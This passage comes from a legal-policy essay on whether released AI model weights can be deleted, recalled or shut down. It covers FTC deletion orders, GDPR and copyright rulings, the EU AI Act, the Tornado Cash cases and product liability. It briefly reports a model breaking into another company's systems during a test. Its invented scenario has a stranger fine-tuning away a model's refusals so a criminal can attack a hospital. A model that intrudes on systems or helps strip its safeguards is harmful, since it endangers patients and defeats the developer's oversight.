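Verification relied mainly on the company's own statements. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a compliance report after a year, which the FTC promised to publish, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The FTC could also demand records with ten days' notice, interview willing staff and pose as a customer. The order did not require an independent expert to search the company's computers. These measures may be enough for a company whose managers can go to prison for lying, although a copy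 on an employee's private disk could still go unnoticed.

The FTC used almost the same wording in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children. According to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), WW had to pay $1.5 million, destroy children's data within 30 days unless their parents consented, and within 90 days destroy any models developed with the data and swear that it had done so.

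Rite Aid's 2023 settlement with the FTC required the pharmacy chain to delete its face recognition images and any algorithms developed from them, and to "direct third parties to delete" theirs. The chain had used face recognition in hundreds of its stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The settlement also banned Rite Aid from using the technology for surveillance for five years and required its chief executive to certify compliance every year.

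The duty to direct third parties is stronger than the one in Article 19 of the GDPR, which only requires a controller to tell recipients about an erasure. But it is of little use when a developer does not know who has downloaded its model and has no contract requiring them to follow its instructions, which is often the case. Rite Aid, by contrast, knew its suppliers and had contracts with them.

The Everalbum order also bound the company's staff and agents, and anyone who acted in concert with them and had notice of the order. If Everalbum had published its face recognition model on Hugging Face, it would have had to delete the download page and its own files. But a hobbyist in another country who already had the weights would not normally have been acting in concert with the company, so the FTC would have needed a separate case against that person.

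### Whether one unlawful record is enough

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's approach a "no bad bytes" rule, because any unlawful data in the training set is enough for the model to be destroyed. Suppose a company earns $50 million from a model trained on 10 million photos, 1,000 of which it obtained unlawfully. If every photo contributed equally, the unlawful ones would account for 0.01% of the earnings, or $5,000, but the company would lose the whole model under the rule.

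Officials have called model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", after an existing remedy that makes wrongdoers give up their gains. Wilf-Townsend objects that ordinary disgorgement covers only gains that the wrongdoing caused. He accepts that deletion was plausibly proportionate in the FTC's past cases, but he is more worried about private lawsuits over very large models. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train, and the threat of losing such an asset could force a company to settle even a minor claim on bad terms.

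He wants judges to consider how culpable the developer was, how much deletion would hurt each side and third parties, and whether a narrower remedy would work. With an open-weight model, the balance of harms would often count against deletion. Researchers and businesses that rely on the official version would lose it, while the person whose data the developer misused would gain less than usual because other copies would survive.

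No judge had applied such a test by 2025. The FTC resolved every investigation that led to a model deletion order without a court ruling on the remedy. A federal court approved the WW order (FTC, 2022), but the parties had already agreed on its terms. Congress has passed no statute on model deletion, so the FTC relies on its general powers to order suitable relief.

The FTC has since become more reluctant to use the remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that data and algorithm deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although all options remained open. He spoke on the day the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. An earlier $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data also required none.

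OkCupid gave nearly three million user photos to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. It also told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had deleted the models trained on them and had not shared the data with third parties. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company knows whether the models still exist elsewhere through licensing or derived models.

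### Whether weights can be personal data

The FTC could order a company to delete a model because the company had built it with people's data, without deciding whether the model still contained any of that data. European privacy law raises the harder question of whether the weights themselves are personal data. If they are, everyone who holds a copy of the model holds personal data, and the right to erasure could apply to all of them. If they are not, a person may only be able to ask for the training data to be deleted.

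Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018), in *Algorithms that remember*, argued early on that some models are personal data because attackers can recover information about the people in the training set. In a model inversion attack, the attacker combines the model with other information about a person. Researchers who did this with a model that calculated doses of a blood-thinning drug could infer the genetic markers of patients whose records had trained the model, given some demographic details about them.

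Critics replied that any good medical model lets people infer things about patients. The question is whether the model reveals more about people in its training data than about everyone else. Suppose an attacker guesses a marker correctly for 60% of patients outside the training set and 75% of patients inside it. The 60% reflects general medical knowledge, and the extra 15 percentage points come from what the model retained about particular patients.

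Veale and colleagues compared such a model to pseudonymised data, which are records with the names removed and the key stored separately. The GDPR treats these records as personal data if someone can use the key to restore the names. In the example, the attacker's other information serves as the key. They cautioned that they knew of no such attack outside research.

Hamburg's data protection authority took the opposite view in July 2024. It argued that a language model stores statistical relationships between fragments of words, and that these fragments contain no information about an identifiable person. On this view, storing the model does not count as processing personal data, and people can exercise their rights only over a system's inputs and outputs.

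The EDPB took a position between these two in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December at the Irish regulator's request. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is no significant risk that someone could extract the data from the model or that a user could obtain the data through queries, even by accident. Regulators must assess this for each model, considering all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use.

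The opinion distinguishes a model that only a company's employees can use from one that is open to the public. This matters for downloaded weights because nobody can limit what people do with their own copies. Suppose each query independently has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing Ana's telephone number. If a company limits each user to 1,000 queries, a user has a 0.1% chance of seeing the number. Someone with the weights could run a million queries, which would give a 63% chance, and could also examine the weights directly.

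The EDPB accepts that a regulator may have to order a developer who trained a model unlawfully to delete the training set "and/or the AI model itself", as quoted by the NALSAR Tech Law Forum, a blog at an Indian law school. The regulator must first consider lesser measures, such as a fine or deleting only the unlawful part of the data, and the order must be proportionate. The EDPB was describing what regulators could do, and did not order anyone to delete a model.

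It is less clear whether Ana could demand this herself under Article 17. Bogen and colleagues stress that lawyers still debate whether the right to erasure covers trained models, although machine learning researchers often assume it does. They consider it extreme to read the law as letting one person's request force a developer to delete a model trained on thousands of other people's data.

The EDPB's position is only partly effective against copies that people have already downloaded. A company that uses someone else's model is responsible for its own processing, and the EDPB expects it to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. A published ruling against the developer would therefore put every business that uses the model on notice. A regulator can also order the developer to notify recipients, but the GDPR doesn't apply to someone who uses a model purely for personal or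 household purposes.

The same weights may be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held, in *EDPS v SRB*, that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone, because some recipients have no reasonable means of identifying the people in them. A hospital with Ana's file might be able to extract information about her from a model that a student with the same model could not. A regulator that wanted every copy deleted might have to consider what different holders could do with it.

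The EDPB also offers developers a way to keep a model they trained unlawfully. If they make it anonymous before using it, the GDPR no longer applies to its later use. A developer that wanted to do this by unlearning would have to show that the personal data were gone from the weights. A model trained only to withhold the data would not be anonymous if someone could still extract them.

Under AB 1008, an amendment to California's privacy act that took effect in January 2025, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems that can output it. This settles in principle that a model can contain personal information, which European regulators have to establish case by case.

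The California law's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the act excludes much publicly available information, so it may not apply to facts a developer found on public web pages. The act also covers only businesses that meet certain thresholds, such as a minimum annual revenue. A business that has sold or shared personal information must tell the recipients to delete it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A developer of an open-weight model could easily invoke that exception for anonymous downloaders, though not for registered ones.

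### Song lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

Copyright law raises the same question about what weights contain, and courts in Germany and England answered it differently within a week of each other in November 2025.

The German music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics, and ChatGPT reproduced them largely word for word in reply to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models contain patterns learned from the whole training set rather than particular texts, and that users are responsible for what they make the models produce.

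The Munich Regional Court disagreed and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, because the output was too long and too similar to the originals for the match to be a coincidence. The court counted this as copying even though the lyrics existed only as numbers from which software calculates probabilities, since a work can be copied in any form. EU law lets developers copy works to analyse them, but the court held that this exception does not cover copies that remain in the finished model. It also found OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the requests had been so simple.

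The court prohibited further infringement and held OpenAI liable for damages. The judgment was not final when issued. A filter on ChatGPT's answers would deal with the outputs but not the copies in the weights, so OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the model, obtain a licence or stop using the model in Germany.

The London case is more relevant to released models because people could download the weights. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence of training in the UK. It argued instead that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" of its photographs into the UK by making the model available there.

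Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an infringing copy can be intangible, so a set of weights could qualify. But she held that something is an infringing copy only if it contains the work or once did. Stable Diffusion was trained on photographs but did not store them, and Getty did not claim otherwise. Getty argued instead that the model was an infringing copy because creating it had involved copying. The judge rejected this argument, but in December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on the point.

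The two judgments are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. GEMA had shown that the models could recite nine particular songs, while Getty accepted that the weights did not store its pictures. If someone proved that an image generator had memorised a photograph, the English judge's reasoning would allow a court to treat the model as a copy. The Munich court did not hold that a model contains every text used to train it.

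If a model's weights contain a copy of a song, every download of the weights makes another copy. German copyright law lets the owner of a work demand that an infringer destroy unlawful copies in its possession and recall those it has distributed, unless this would be disproportionate. A right holder could use both powers against the developer of an open-weight model. GEMA did not need them against OpenAI, which kept the weights of the models in the case on its own servers.

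A ruling for Getty on appeal in the UK could affect businesses that have Stable Diffusion on their computers. Someone who possesses an infringing copy in the course of business is liable if they know or have reason to believe that it infringes, and a court can order them to hand it over. Private users would mostly be safe. Copyright owners could pursue companies that use a model and sites that host it, but would have little reason to trace thousands of hobbyists, because a songwriter's losses depend mainly on large-scale use.

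### What the EU can demand from a provider

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Act does not require anyone to prove that the model contains protected data. The Commission has been able to enforce Article 93 since 2 August 2026.

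The Commission can first request documents and evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts. It can then hold a structured dialogue with the provider, which may offer to take its own measures. If these are adequate, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. Otherwise it can request measures under Article 93. It can fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

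The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products that people build around a model, but not for models themselves. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop a system being made available in the supply chain. Recall means any measure that aims to get a system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it.

If the Commission applies these definitions to models, withdrawing an open-weight model is fairly straightforward. The provider would delete its download pages and ask hosting sites to remove known copies. Recall is harder. In practice, the provider would warn the users and companies it knows about and offer a safer replacement.

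The definitions refer to measures that "aim" at a result, so a provider that took all these steps would probably comply even if some copies survived. The Commission could take a stricter view, and no court has interpreted the provision.

Article 93 applies to providers, which leaves out most people who modify a model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. National authorities have separate powers over AI systems, which they could use against a company that builds a product on a recalled model, but not against someone who merely keeps a copy of the model.

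A recital in the Act asks developers to notify the Commission early about the most powerful models. According to the recital, early notice is especially valuable for open-source models because compliance may be harder to achieve after release. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice similarly encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to those who build on the model, since developers can hardly monitor its use later.

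The Commission does not appear to have ordered the recall of any model by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power.

### California's shutdown duty

California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required developers to build in the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly before they started training certain AI models. The requirement would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

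Under the bill, a full shutdown meant stopping training and shutting off the model and its modified versions, but only where the developer controlled them. Open-source developers had feared they would have to disable other people's copies, and the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted changes to make the limit clear. Without that limit, no developer could have complied after publishing a model's weights, so the bill would in effect have banned their release.

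The limit made the duty practicable, but least useful for models with published weights, where a mistake is hardest to correct. A company that sold access to its model would have needed a way to stop everyone from using it, but one that had published the weights could have complied by switching off its own servers while thousands of other people went on running the model.

Another part of the bill would have mattered more for open weights. It prohibited developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. Newsom criticised the bill for a different reason, that it regulated models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53, the frontier AI law he signed a year later, contains no shutdown duty.

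### Blocking models in the United States

Transformer reported in December 2026 that members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models. None of the proposals has become law.

Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

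For open-weight models, the timing of a block matters more than its strength. The MONITOR Act's approach would let a regulator refuse approval while the developer still had the only copies, if the final definition of a release covers free downloads. A block issued a month after publication would be too late for existing copies. Evaluators inside a company could help by finding a danger before release.

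The US federal government already runs a voluntary safety review of AI models, but has disclosed little about it. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because the chip maker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies campaigned to protect them.

MacCarthy considers the exclusion a mistake. Meta disclosed in August that its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's systems during a security test, and that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version. He sees no reason to test that version less rigorously just because anyone will be able to download it. Opponents argue that testing is pointless when users can strip out the safeguards within minutes, but that is a reason to test altered versions of open models too, as OpenAI did with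 gpt-oss.

He also wants the government to ban models that fail their tests, and rejects the argument that nobody could enforce a ban. People need somewhere to download a model and computers to run it on, and US law can reach both Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would avoid them.

This plan suits the largest models, which most people can use only through cloud companies, better than small ones that run at home and can spread over BitTorrent. MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach foreign data centres and developers. He suggests cooperating with China, beginning with talks on AI safety planned for September 2026, and making access to the American market conditional on passing the tests.

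## Who has been held liable for systems that cannot be undone

Dutch judges and an American jury have each convicted a founder of Tornado Cash, although neither man could switch the program off. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a developer is liable for harm that a stranger caused with released model weights. The closest case, Getty's claim against Stability AI, was about copyright.

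An invented case helps show how far existing law would reach. In January 2027 a company in the EU releases the weights of a language model. In March its researchers discover that the model can break into hospital computer systems. By then a stranger has fine-tuned a copy to stop refusing dangerous requests and posted it online. In June a criminal uses the altered copy to shut down a hospital's computers and publish its patients' files. The hospital has to postpone Ana's operation, and the delay causes a lasting injury that costs her €400,000. The police never find the criminal, so Ana seeks compensation from the developer.

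### Alexey Pertsev's conviction

Alexey Pertsev, a Russian programmer living in the Netherlands, founded Tornado Cash with Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. On 14 May 2024 the Court of East Brabant (2024) convicted him of habitual money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. It found that Tornado Cash had concealed the origin of 535,809 ether, worth about $1.2 billion, that came from 36 hacks.

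The court accepted that it was "practically impossible" to take Tornado Cash offline. The pools were permanent, and from May 2020 the website that gave people easy access to them ran on a file-sharing system with no central copy to delete.

Pertsev argued that users were responsible for misuse and that he no longer had influence over the contracts. The court answered that the contracts' unstoppable nature was "not an accidental circumstance", because the founders had chosen it. According to the judiciary's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, if he had wanted to be able to act against abuse, "he should have built it in". The EDPB reasons the same way when it refuses to accept technical impossibility as an excuse for not erasing data.

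The conviction rested on three findings:

1. Tornado Cash itself did the laundering, because breaking the link between deposits and withdrawals concealed where the money came from. Under Dutch law, a person can conceal criminal money without having control of it, so it made no difference that the founders never held users' ether.
2. The founders were responsible for what Tornado Cash did. They had designed and launched it, and they kept working on it. In December 2020 they transferred its governance to holders of a new token, but no vote could change the pools, and the founders and a few investors received 30% of the tokens.
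3. Pertsev had conditional intent, which means that he knowingly accepted a significant chance that the ether came from crime.

The evidence of intent was strong. Hackers' proceeds made up almost 30% of the ether deposited in Tornado Cash. Pertsev took part in chats about the hacks, and police and victims wrote to him for help. The founders knew about the theft of about $600 million from the game Axie Infinity before almost $450 million of it passed through Tornado Cash in April and May 2022. Their standard reply to people who asked for help was that they could do nothing.

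The founders added some safeguards, but the court gave them little weight. One tool let users prove where their money came from, which a thief could choose not to do. Another checked deposits against a list of sanctioned addresses. Thieves could avoid this check by first moving the money to a different address, and Pertsev admitted he had known it would not stop hackers.

The court also said that even without control of the pools, he could have stopped promoting Tornado Cash, warned people about its misuse and reported the criminal deposits to the authorities. Instead he kept improving it until his arrest in August 2022, and he had a financial interest in its success because he held its tokens.

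In Hertoghs advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024), Judith de Boer, a Dutch lawyer who now represents Pertsev, criticised the judgment. She argued that only people can commit crimes, just as a driver, not the car, causes an accident. In her view, the court was wrong to treat the software as the launderer and then hold its makers responsible for what it did.

Her argument about timing is better. Much of the evidence of what Pertsev knew dates from after May 2020, when the founders gave up control of the pools, and she asks what he could have done by then. The court answered that criminal use had been foreseeable from the start, since an international anti-money-laundering body had warned about such services in 2014. It also pointed to his continued work on the website and on the relayers, which help users withdraw money anonymously. The case against him is therefore stronger for the parts he kept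 developing than for the fixed pools alone.

Pertsev's conviction is not final. He appealed within two days, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024). He left detention in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. At a preliminary hearing, his lawyers questioned how the prosecution had traced the stolen money and challenged its claim that most transactions went through the website. That claim rested on 123 records from one relayer over one week, according to L0la L33tz's *Pertsev Appeal* (2025). The court had not set a date for the main hearing when DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) appeared, though the moderator of a panel on the case hoped it would take place in 2027.

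### Roman Storm's split verdict

On 6 August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to run a money transmitting business without a licence, which carries a prison sentence of up to five years. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. The retrial is set for April 2027, and Storm's motion for an acquittal was still pending when the court set the date.

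According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), both sides seemed to accept that Storm had not laundered money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people used it lawfully. They disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part in the crimes.

The prosecution said that Storm kept running and promoting Tornado Cash when he knew it was moving criminal money. The founders made more than $12 million from it, according to the US Attorney's statement in the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). The defence compared the service to a hammer or an encrypted messaging app, which people can use for good or ill, and said that Storm had tried to block some users.

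Two pretrial rulings had weakened Storm's position. Judge Katherine Polk Failla held that a money transmitter need not control the money (Feder and Crawford, 2024, *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement*). She also held that the constitutional protection of free speech does not cover what code does. The Fifth Circuit later ruled that the fixed pools were not property, but the case continued because the charges concerned Storm's conduct, not the ownership of the code.

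Mayer Brown infers that the jury was not persuaded by his argument that he could not control who used the service. That may be right, but juries do not give reasons, and under the judge's reading of the law this one could convict without finding that he controlled anyone's money. The verdict is therefore weak evidence of how jurors would treat a developer who had lost control of a model.

Government policy adds to the uncertainty. In April 2025 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors to stop charging regulatory violations, such as unlicensed money transmitting, in digital asset cases. The case against Storm still went ahead, on the basis that he knew he was moving criminal proceeds.

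### Whether prosecutors could charge the model's developer

The Dutch court's main point, that people who choose an irreversible design can't use its irreversibility as a defence, would apply equally to the company that released the model. The rest of the court's reasoning fits less well, because Tornado Cash's pools did the concealing themselves, on a network where the founders had launched them, while the model ran on the criminal's own computer after a stranger had altered it.

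In the comments on *I didn't launder the cash, your honor. The robot did* (2024), a post on the finance blog Moneyness, a reader asked what would have happened if Pertsev had only published the code and someone else had put it on the blockchain. The blogger, who supported the conviction, replied that the charge would probably fall on the person who launched the program, as long as Pertsev had not worked with that person or collected royalties. Publishing model weights is closer to this example than to what Pertsev did.

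Conditional intent would also be harder to prove. If a million people download the model and ten of them attack hospitals, one user in 100,000 is a criminal, whereas almost a third of the ether in Tornado Cash was stolen. Pertsev's case would be a closer precedent for someone who publishes a model made mainly for abuse, such as an image generator trained to undress real people.

The company's conduct after March could still matter. If it withdraws the model, warns hospitals and tells the authorities, it will have done what the Dutch court said Pertsev should have done. If it keeps advertising the model and makes it better at breaking into computers, prosecutors would have evidence of knowledge and continued involvement similar to that in Pertsev's case. Storm's conviction is less useful to them because it depended on a law requiring a licence to move money, and publishing weights does not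 require a comparable licence.

Even a successful prosecution might do little for Ana, because a prison sentence does not pay for her injury.

### Tulip Trading and the duty to intervene

An English case raised the possibility that people who maintain software have to intervene when a user needs help. Tulip Trading was a company associated with Craig Wright, a computer scientist who claimed to have invented Bitcoin. It said it had lost access to a large amount of bitcoin after hackers broke into his computer. It sued the main developers of four Bitcoin networks to make them write a software patch that would restore its control of the coins.

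The High Court dismissed the claim without a trial because it saw no realistic prospect of success. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 3 February 2023. It found it arguable that developers owe fiduciary duties to coin owners, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *English Court of Appeal cryptoasset network software developers may owe fiduciary duties* (2023). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must act loyally in someone else's interests. In a passage quoted by White & Case, the court said the duty might even include "a duty to act to introduce code".

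Lord Justice Birss's reasoning depended on who controlled the networks. He saw much to be said for Tulip's case if, as it claimed, the "decentralised governance of bitcoin is a myth", according to EIP's *Is owning cryptocurrency like owning shares in a company?*. The developers denied having that control. They cannot make a patch take effect if thousands of independent node operators can reject it. The court left the question of who had control for the trial.

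Tulip dropped the case before trial, on 16 April 2024 (Law360, *Craig Wright's Tulip Trading discontinues High Court of England and Wales claim*, 2024), after a High Court judge had found in other proceedings that Wright was not Bitcoin's inventor. The Court of Appeal's ruling therefore establishes only that such a claim was arguable enough to go to trial. No court found that the developers owed Tulip anything, or that Tulip had owned the coins.

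A duty of this kind would do little for Ana. The company can publish a safer model, but the criminal can ignore it and lose nothing, so the company has even less power over existing copies than Bitcoin's developers have over their networks. Ana's position also differs from that of Tulip, which claimed that the developers had its property in their care, because she had no dealings with the company.

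### The Data Act's stop function

The EU's Data Act, a law on access to data, deals with control earlier, when someone designs or offers a program. Article 36 covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. The seller of an application that uses such contracts, or the business that sets them up for others, must make sure they can be stopped or interrupted. The seller or business must also assess whether the contracts meet this and other requirements, such as protection against manipulation, and declare that they do.

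Suppose a smart contract sends a tractor's sensor data to a repair shop each time the shop pays €2. A stop function can be as simple as a stored switch that the contract checks before each transfer. If a fault makes the contract send the data to strangers, the operator sets the switch to "off", and every node refuses further transfers. Recipients keep the data already sent, and earlier entries stay on the chain.

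Article 36 has applied since 12 September 2025, but it would not have covered Tornado Cash, which did not carry out data-sharing agreements. A similar rule for financial contracts would have prohibited the founders from giving up control of the pools in 2020. Someone would then have kept that control, and thieves, governments or the holder could have misused it.

The European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 in November 2025, in the same package as its changes to the GDPR. The member states and the European Parliament had not agreed on a final text by late October 2026, so the deletion had not taken effect.

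A stop function works on a ledger because the nodes have to agree with each other, which copies of a model don't have to do. The developer could supply software that requires permission from its server before the model answers, but the weights are only numbers, so the stranger could load them into other software without that check. The choice is therefore the same as with California's vetoed shutdown rule. A duty that covered every copy would amount to a ban on open weights, and one limited to copies under the developer's control would not have protected the hospital.

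### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation if a breach of the regulation causes them damage. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that damage includes distress, with no minimum level of seriousness, but that a breach alone does not give a right to compensation. A controller involved in the unlawful processing escapes liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

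This fits the case of the shop that wrote Ana's name on Bitcoin. If a stalker found her through that entry, she could claim compensation from the shop, which chose to publish her name where it could not delete it. If some node operators were also responsible for the same processing, she could still claim the full sum from the shop without first tracing thousands of strangers, and the shop could then recover the operators' shares from them.

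Under Article 82, a claim over the attack on the hospital would mainly be against the hospital itself. The Court of Justice held in December 2023 that an attack by outsiders does not by itself excuse a controller, so the hospital would have to show that its security had been adequate. The developer does not become a controller of the hospital's files just because a criminal used its model to steal them.

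The result would be different if the developer had unlawfully trained the model on Ana's records and the altered copy revealed them. She could then argue that the developer's own breach had caused the disclosure. Article 82 is therefore better suited to compensating people for harm from the personal data in a model than for harm from the model's capabilities.

### Product liability from December 2026

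The EU's new product liability directive is a more promising basis for Ana's claim. It requires proof that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it could cover the hypothetical model released in January 2027 but not models released earlier.

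The directive covers Ana's injury, including any medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the destruction or corruption of private data, but publishing her medical file neither destroys nor corrupts it. The directive does not treat mere information, such as the contents of an e-book or source code alone, as a product. The developer might argue that a file of weights is only information, but a file that a computer can use to generate answers is more like software.

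#### Whether the model is defective

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Ana's difficulty is that many useful products are dangerous when misused. A kitchen knife isn't defective just because someone can stab a person with it. Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, but it is uncertain whether that includes a deliberate attack on a hospital.

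Her argument would be stronger if the company had broken a safety rule or had advertised safeguards that anyone could remove in minutes. Courts may also take a recall into account, so a Commission order under the AI Act could help her prove the defect, though it would not compensate her.

#### What counts as control

A court normally judges a product as it was when it reached the market. If the manufacturer keeps control after that, the court judges the product as it was when the manufacturer gave up control. Under the directive, a manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, or if it carries out or consents to changes to the product.

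It is unclear how this applies to open weights. The company can publish a new version but can't install it on anyone's computer. If a court decides that being able to publish updates counts as control, the company could be liable for failing to issue one needed for safety. A court might also find that the company consented to the stranger's changes, because its licence allowed modification. If a court rejects both arguments, the company's control ended when it released the weights.

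Even then, the company might be liable, because the model already had the ability to attack hospitals in January. The directive allows a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time, unless a member state has excluded it. But the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what this company knew. If a standard test would have revealed the danger, the company can't use the defence on the grounds that it didn't run the test.

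The company would probably blame the stranger who removed the refusals. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the new version, but a hobbyist who uploads a model for free probably doesn't. The outcome for the original company may depend on how the court describes the defect. The stranger created the defect if it is the lack of refusals, but the company created it if it is the model's hacking ability or how easily the refusals could be removed.

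#### The open-source exception

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The outcome of the case could therefore depend on who released the model.

| Who released the model | Likely position |
|---|---|
| A university lab, free and with no commercial purpose | Exempt |
| A company that charges for the download | Covered |
| A company that gives it away in return for personal data it uses for advertising | Covered |
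| A company that gives it away and sells access to a version on its own servers | Uncertain, because the free release may promote the paid service |
| A software firm that builds the university's model into a product it sells | The firm is liable for defects in its product, and the university stays exempt |

The exception is meant for software that people can freely use, change and share, but many open-weight licences prohibit certain uses. A model whose licence forbids military use, for example, might not qualify as open-source.

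### Proving that the model made the difference

Ana would still have to link her injury to the model. Suppose such a criminal would succeed in 3% of attacks with other available tools and in 3.2% with this model. If the model never gets in the way, the chance that a particular successful attack depended on it is

(3.2 − 3) / 3.2 = 6.25%.

English courts generally require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures, the model would have to more than double the success rate, to above 6%, to meet that test. Evidence about the particular attack, such as the criminal's saved conversations with the model, could help Ana more than any average. Under the directive, a court can also presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and Ana shows that it is likely.

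In the invented case, the stranger copied the model before the company learned of the danger in March, so deleting the download page that month would not have prevented the attack. A warning then might have, because the hospital would have had three months to repair its systems. Ana should therefore focus on the decision to release the model in January and on any failure to warn hospitals in March. A complaint that the company did not recall the model would be weak.

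Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability. Developers know that people strip safeguards from open models, because researchers have shown it repeatedly. They may not know which dangerous ability a user will uncover, but testing an altered copy before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, makes it harder to claim ignorance. The Hangzhou court similarly expected the NFT marketplace to check pictures before minting because infringement was a predictable risk of its business.

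If Ana wins, the directive does not let the company pay her less on the grounds that the criminal also contributed to her injury. A company with €50 million could pay one claim of €400,000. But if an attack injured 10,000 people as badly, their claims would total €4 billion, and the company would be bankrupt after paying each of them €5,000, or 1.25% of their loss. Liability is therefore least able to compensate victims of mass harm, which is the main worry about hazardous capabilities. It may deter a rich company from taking risks, but a company with few assets has much less to lose.

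### The case against holding developers liable

Many software developers fear that these cases will discourage useful work. Lawyers quoted by New Law Journal (2023) warned that a victory for Tulip would have exposed all open-source contributors to claims, possibly for billions, from people they had never dealt with. At the 2026 panel organised around Pertsev's appeal, the general counsel of a blockchain company predicted that developers would leave the EU. A human rights lawyer who has political asylum from Kazakhstan described privacy tools as protection for activists against authoritarian governments.

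The DeFi Education Fund, which published the panel's arguments, campaigns for the industry, and de Boer took part as Pertsev's lawyer, but that doesn't make their examples wrong. Encryption protects bank customers and also helps extortionists, and security researchers need the same password-cracking programs that thieves use. If every developer were liable for every misuse, many would stop publishing or add spyware and remote switches to their programs. De Boer also asked whether someone who cannot change a program should be responsible forever for what other people do with it.

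The blog Moneyness replies that a complete exemption would be easy to exploit. Criminals have long used intermediaries to distance themselves from crimes, and automated code can serve the same purpose. The blog compares Tornado Cash to the business of Jonathan Wild in eighteenth-century London. Since 1692, English law had punished people who knowingly accepted stolen goods, so Wild never handled any. Instead, he arranged for thieves to return goods to their owners for a reward. Parliament responded in 1718 by banning people from taking such rewards without prosecuting the thief, and a court condemned Wild under that law in 1725.

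This reply works better for Tornado Cash than for AI models. The blogger concedes that the law treats financial services differently from other products, and that a developer of ordinary software would not have faced the same charge. He also argues that people should be free to build and profit from automated privacy services only if they make a genuine effort to keep criminal money out. A developer of open weights could make a comparable effort by filtering hazardous material from the training data, since refusals added after training are easy to remove.

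The fear of endless liability is a good argument against holding developers responsible for everything users do, but not against making a company pay if it skipped a test that would have revealed the danger. The product liability directive also sets a time limit, normally ten years after the product reached the market and up to 25 for injuries that take a long time to appear. Its exception for non-commercial software protects much academic research. But if a university had released the model, the criminal could have used it in the same way, and Ana would have had to prove fault under national law or bear the loss herself.

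## Deciding before a release that cannot be reversed

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it may do better to wait and learn more about the model first, even if it expects the release to do more good than harm. If it waits, it can still publish the weights later.

### What a year's delay is worth

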